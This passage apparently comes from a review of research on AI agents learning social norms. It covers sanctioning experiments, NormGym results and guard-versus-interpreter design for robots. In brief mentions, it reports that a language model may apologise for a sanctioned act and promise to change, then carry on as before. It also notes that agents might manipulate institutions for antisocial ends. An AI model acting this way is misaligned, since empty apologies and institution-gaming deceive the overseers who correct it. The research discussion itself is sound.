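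Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In one condition there was no rule. In another, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the colour that other agents saw, and whoever hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. A further condition added a "silly rule", under which eating one harmless berry also marked the agent.

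Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When a rule forbade it, they first learned to punish violations and then to avoid the berry. They avoided poisoning best when the silly rule was also in force, because it gave them more practice at recognising and punishing violations, and that skill carried over to the useful rule. Some populations with only the useful rule also went back to hitting innocent agents, while those with both rules did not.

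The gain in total reward was temporary. Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, and a mistaken one lowers it by 55. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the silly rule's advantage on this measure was statistically robust only in the third and fourth.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment (2018)* had already suggested a different benefit. In a group with many rules that take little effort, members often see whether others enforce them, and can judge from this whether those people would enforce the important rules.

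These results help the proposal by showing that an agent that has learned to avoid punishment can benefit from knowledge it doesn't have. Köster and colleagues give the example of Latin American cooks who add ash to the pot when they prepare maize. Most can't explain the custom, but it helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents the potentially fatal disease pellagra. In the experiment, however, the designers supplied the knowledge. They decided which berries were forbidden, marked every offender without error, and rewarded agents for punishing. The agents learned to live under a perfect classification institution and never encountered a berry that it had not classified.

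### Finding out which authority counts

Sarkar and colleagues studied a newcomer that has to find a community's institution before it can rely on it. The community shares an orchard where agents can pick five kinds of fruit, and one or more "chieftains" announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The established members follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who departs from the group's practice. The newcomer, built on GPT-4, is told only to "be a good citizen".

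Some newcomers had a *normative module*. Before acting, they predicted whether the community and each chieftain would criticise the action. They then gave more weight to chieftains whose announcements matched the community's criticism. If the weight halved with every mismatch, for example, a chieftain whom everybody ignored would have an eighth of the original weight after three rounds.

When the only chieftain called for apples and nobody listened, newcomers without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism. Newcomers with the module almost stopped when they had five established members to learn from, but still tended to obey the chieftain when they had only one. In another experiment, several chieftains made announcements and the community followed one of them. Newcomers with the module followed that chieftain at least 90% of the time in every setting, while those without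 it often failed to settle on the right fruit. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

An agent that can identify the authority in ordinary cases knows whom to ask in an unusual one, which is what the proposal needs. The orchard doesn't test how agents handle unusual cases, because the chieftains always name a fruit and leave nothing to interpret. The module also leads an agent to adopt the community's norms, whatever they are. If everybody in a warehouse ignored the safety officer, a newcomer with the module would learn to do the same. During the minting wave on Moltbook, an agent with the module would probably have concluded that minting was fine.

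*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction (2024)* describes a similar limit. Its agents infer a community's norms by observation and then comply with them, but they don't reason about what a norm is for. People usually follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules when it is worth the effort. The agents can follow learned rules, but they can't adjust them or agree on new ones.

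### Newcomers with a hidden norm to learn

The most demanding test so far is NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine other agents and has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community enforces one of 50 norms, and the newcomer isn't told which. The norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training text. They restrict where agents may go, how or when they move, how they queue, and who may use which seat or door. A violator gets a red cross that everyone can see.

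The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. It then has to run errands in new episodes, relying on whatever it wrote down about the norm. Li and colleagues set up each of these episodes so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Both errands done without a violation, familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
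| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Route planner, given the norm | 100% | 100% |
| Route planner, not given the norm | 0% | 0% |

The errands were easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals on familiar layouts. Most of the difficulty was in discovering the norm. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score by 46.7 points, to 9.3 points below a perfect score.

People reached 88%, but that overstates their typical performance. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. They used the 88% figure to show that the tasks were solvable.

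How the models learned matters more than their scores. Their beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief even after seeing others make 173 moves that broke the supposed norm without penalty, and dropped it only after being penalized itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

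An agent can acceptably learn from its own mistakes when the norm concerns a queue in a café, but a robotaxi that learned about school buses this way would have to pass one illegally before it learned not to. Learning is also easier in NormGym than it usually is, because the sanction is immediate, visible and always correct. In Austin, the citations and the school district's letter came after the event, and engineers still had to find out which part of the software was responsible.

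Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on choosing permitted actions and judging others' actions, then tested it on norms it had not seen. Its score rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from what others did. Larger models may respond better to such training, but the study did not test them.

### Recognising a norm and minding a sanction

Models do much better with norms they already know. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking on doors, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat, first as text and then as comic strips. Each model answered eight questions per story, such as what the norm was and whether anybody had broken it. The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly with text and 83.58% with comic strips. These models, which included GPT-4o and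 Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind today's, so the gap between the two formats may have narrowed.

The hardest stories were those about metanorms, where a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who failed to object. Median accuracy on these was 75%, compared with 95.8% on stories about ordinary violations. This weakness matters for the proposal because one explanation of why people punish is that others would think less of them if they didn't. However, none of the stories contained a gap in the rules. All five norms are familiar, and the models only had to recognise them.

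An agent can also recognise a norm without caring about it. Hadfield and Weingast assume only that agents avoid costs, but what counts as a cost for a language model is uncertain. Anagnou and Salge warn against relying on research on people to settle this. Many definitions of norms presuppose human psychology, such as shared intentions and beliefs about what others believe. Language models may produce norm-like behaviour by other means, or lack what makes human norms work. Anagnou and Salge suggest looking at behaviour first. If a pattern disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish each other, sanctions were maintaining it. They also warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before.

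The evidence they review is mixed. In one study, models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of six gave in to the majority more often when social pressure was higher, for example when the ballot was named or the others were colleagues they would go on working with. They acted as though approval mattered to them, probably because people in their training text act that way. In another study, agents could pay to punish each other in a game of repeated donations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources. In a third, with agents prompted to be bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly everyone cheating and with agents coordinating their punishment on those who had punished the cheats.

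### When agents accept different norms

Agents that understand norms and care about sanctions can still disagree about which norm applies. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that are trained separately by different companies and then have to share the benefits of cooperation.

Suppose two companies' agents can adopt a plan that gives them 4 and 1, or one that gives them 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The first plan has the larger total and the second is more equal, so each can be defended on a reasonable principle. An agent trained to maximise the total and one trained to favour equality may therefore choose different plans and get nothing. In the experiments, agents trained on different principles did much worse together than agents that shared one. In one of the games, they also mistook each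 other's principles for cheating and punished each other.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that each accept a list of principles. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following another principle on its list, and if so picks again from that list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles it accepts. In the simpler game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common.

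However, accepting more plans can leave an agent with less. If an agent that accepts both plans meets one that accepts only equal shares, it will get an equal share, even if it would have earned 4 under the other plan. Each company therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list, and if both do, the agents may again get nothing.

A public ruling could settle the matter, as it did for the two charger owners, but only if both companies recognise the same institution. A company that expects to lose before one institution has a reason to support another. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to choose or manipulate institutions for antisocial purposes. Their module wouldn't solve this problem. If a community were split evenly between two chieftains, each chieftain's announcements would match only about half of the criticism, and the newcomer would have no good reason to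 prefer either.

### What happens to the guarantees

Researchers in formal methods can reply that interpretation gives up guarantees, which are the main thing they have to offer. A guard with a complete model rules out violations, while an interpreting agent only makes them less likely. NormGym shows the difference even for a norm that everybody knows. The route planner succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, told the same norm, succeeded 90.7% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would complete ten tasks in a row only 38% of the time. Using a jury doesn't restore the guarantee, because nobody can prove in advance how it will rule.

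The guarantee never covered situations that the rules didn't foresee. The planner is perfect because its simulated café contains every situation that can arise. In the corridor with the fallen worker, the guard that forbids stopping keeps its guarantee by driving the robot into a person. Interpreting the rule might lead to a mistake there, but following it as written certainly does.

This answer is convincing only for gaps that the agent notices, because the institution can't respond unless the agent asks. A robot that can see the worker and knows the rule can recognise that the rule gives an absurd result, and ask. Waymo's software detected no such problem with school buses because it misread the situation and applied a rule it already had. The buying agent in the fish auction received the same label for spoiled hake as for fresh, so it had no reason to ask.

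A jury can also be too slow. It may be fast enough for choosing a supplier, but a robot a few metres from a casualty needs an answer in a fraction of a second. The robot would have to rely on software that predicts the jury's decision, so its choice would be only as reliable as that prediction.

Designers can keep part of the guarantee by limiting what the interpreter may change. Let $g(h)$ be the next states that a guard permits after history $h$, and $i(h)$ those that the interpreter finds acceptable. If the system may enter only states in

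$$g(h) \cap i(h)$$

then every run that remains is one the guard already allowed, so its proof that nothing forbidden happens still holds on the model. The system can get stuck if the two sets have no state in common. This arrangement suits extra caution, such as slowing down near something that might be a construction zone.

It doesn't help the fallen worker, because the interpreter has to permit a stop that the guard forbids. For such cases, the designer would have to decide beforehand which norms an interpreter may suspend. The designer could include "never stop in the corridor" but should exclude "never drive into an obstacle you have detected", which would then keep whatever guarantee it had. The corridor norm would hold only until an interpreter suspended it, so whoever designs the robot behind would have to leave enough distance for a sudden stop.
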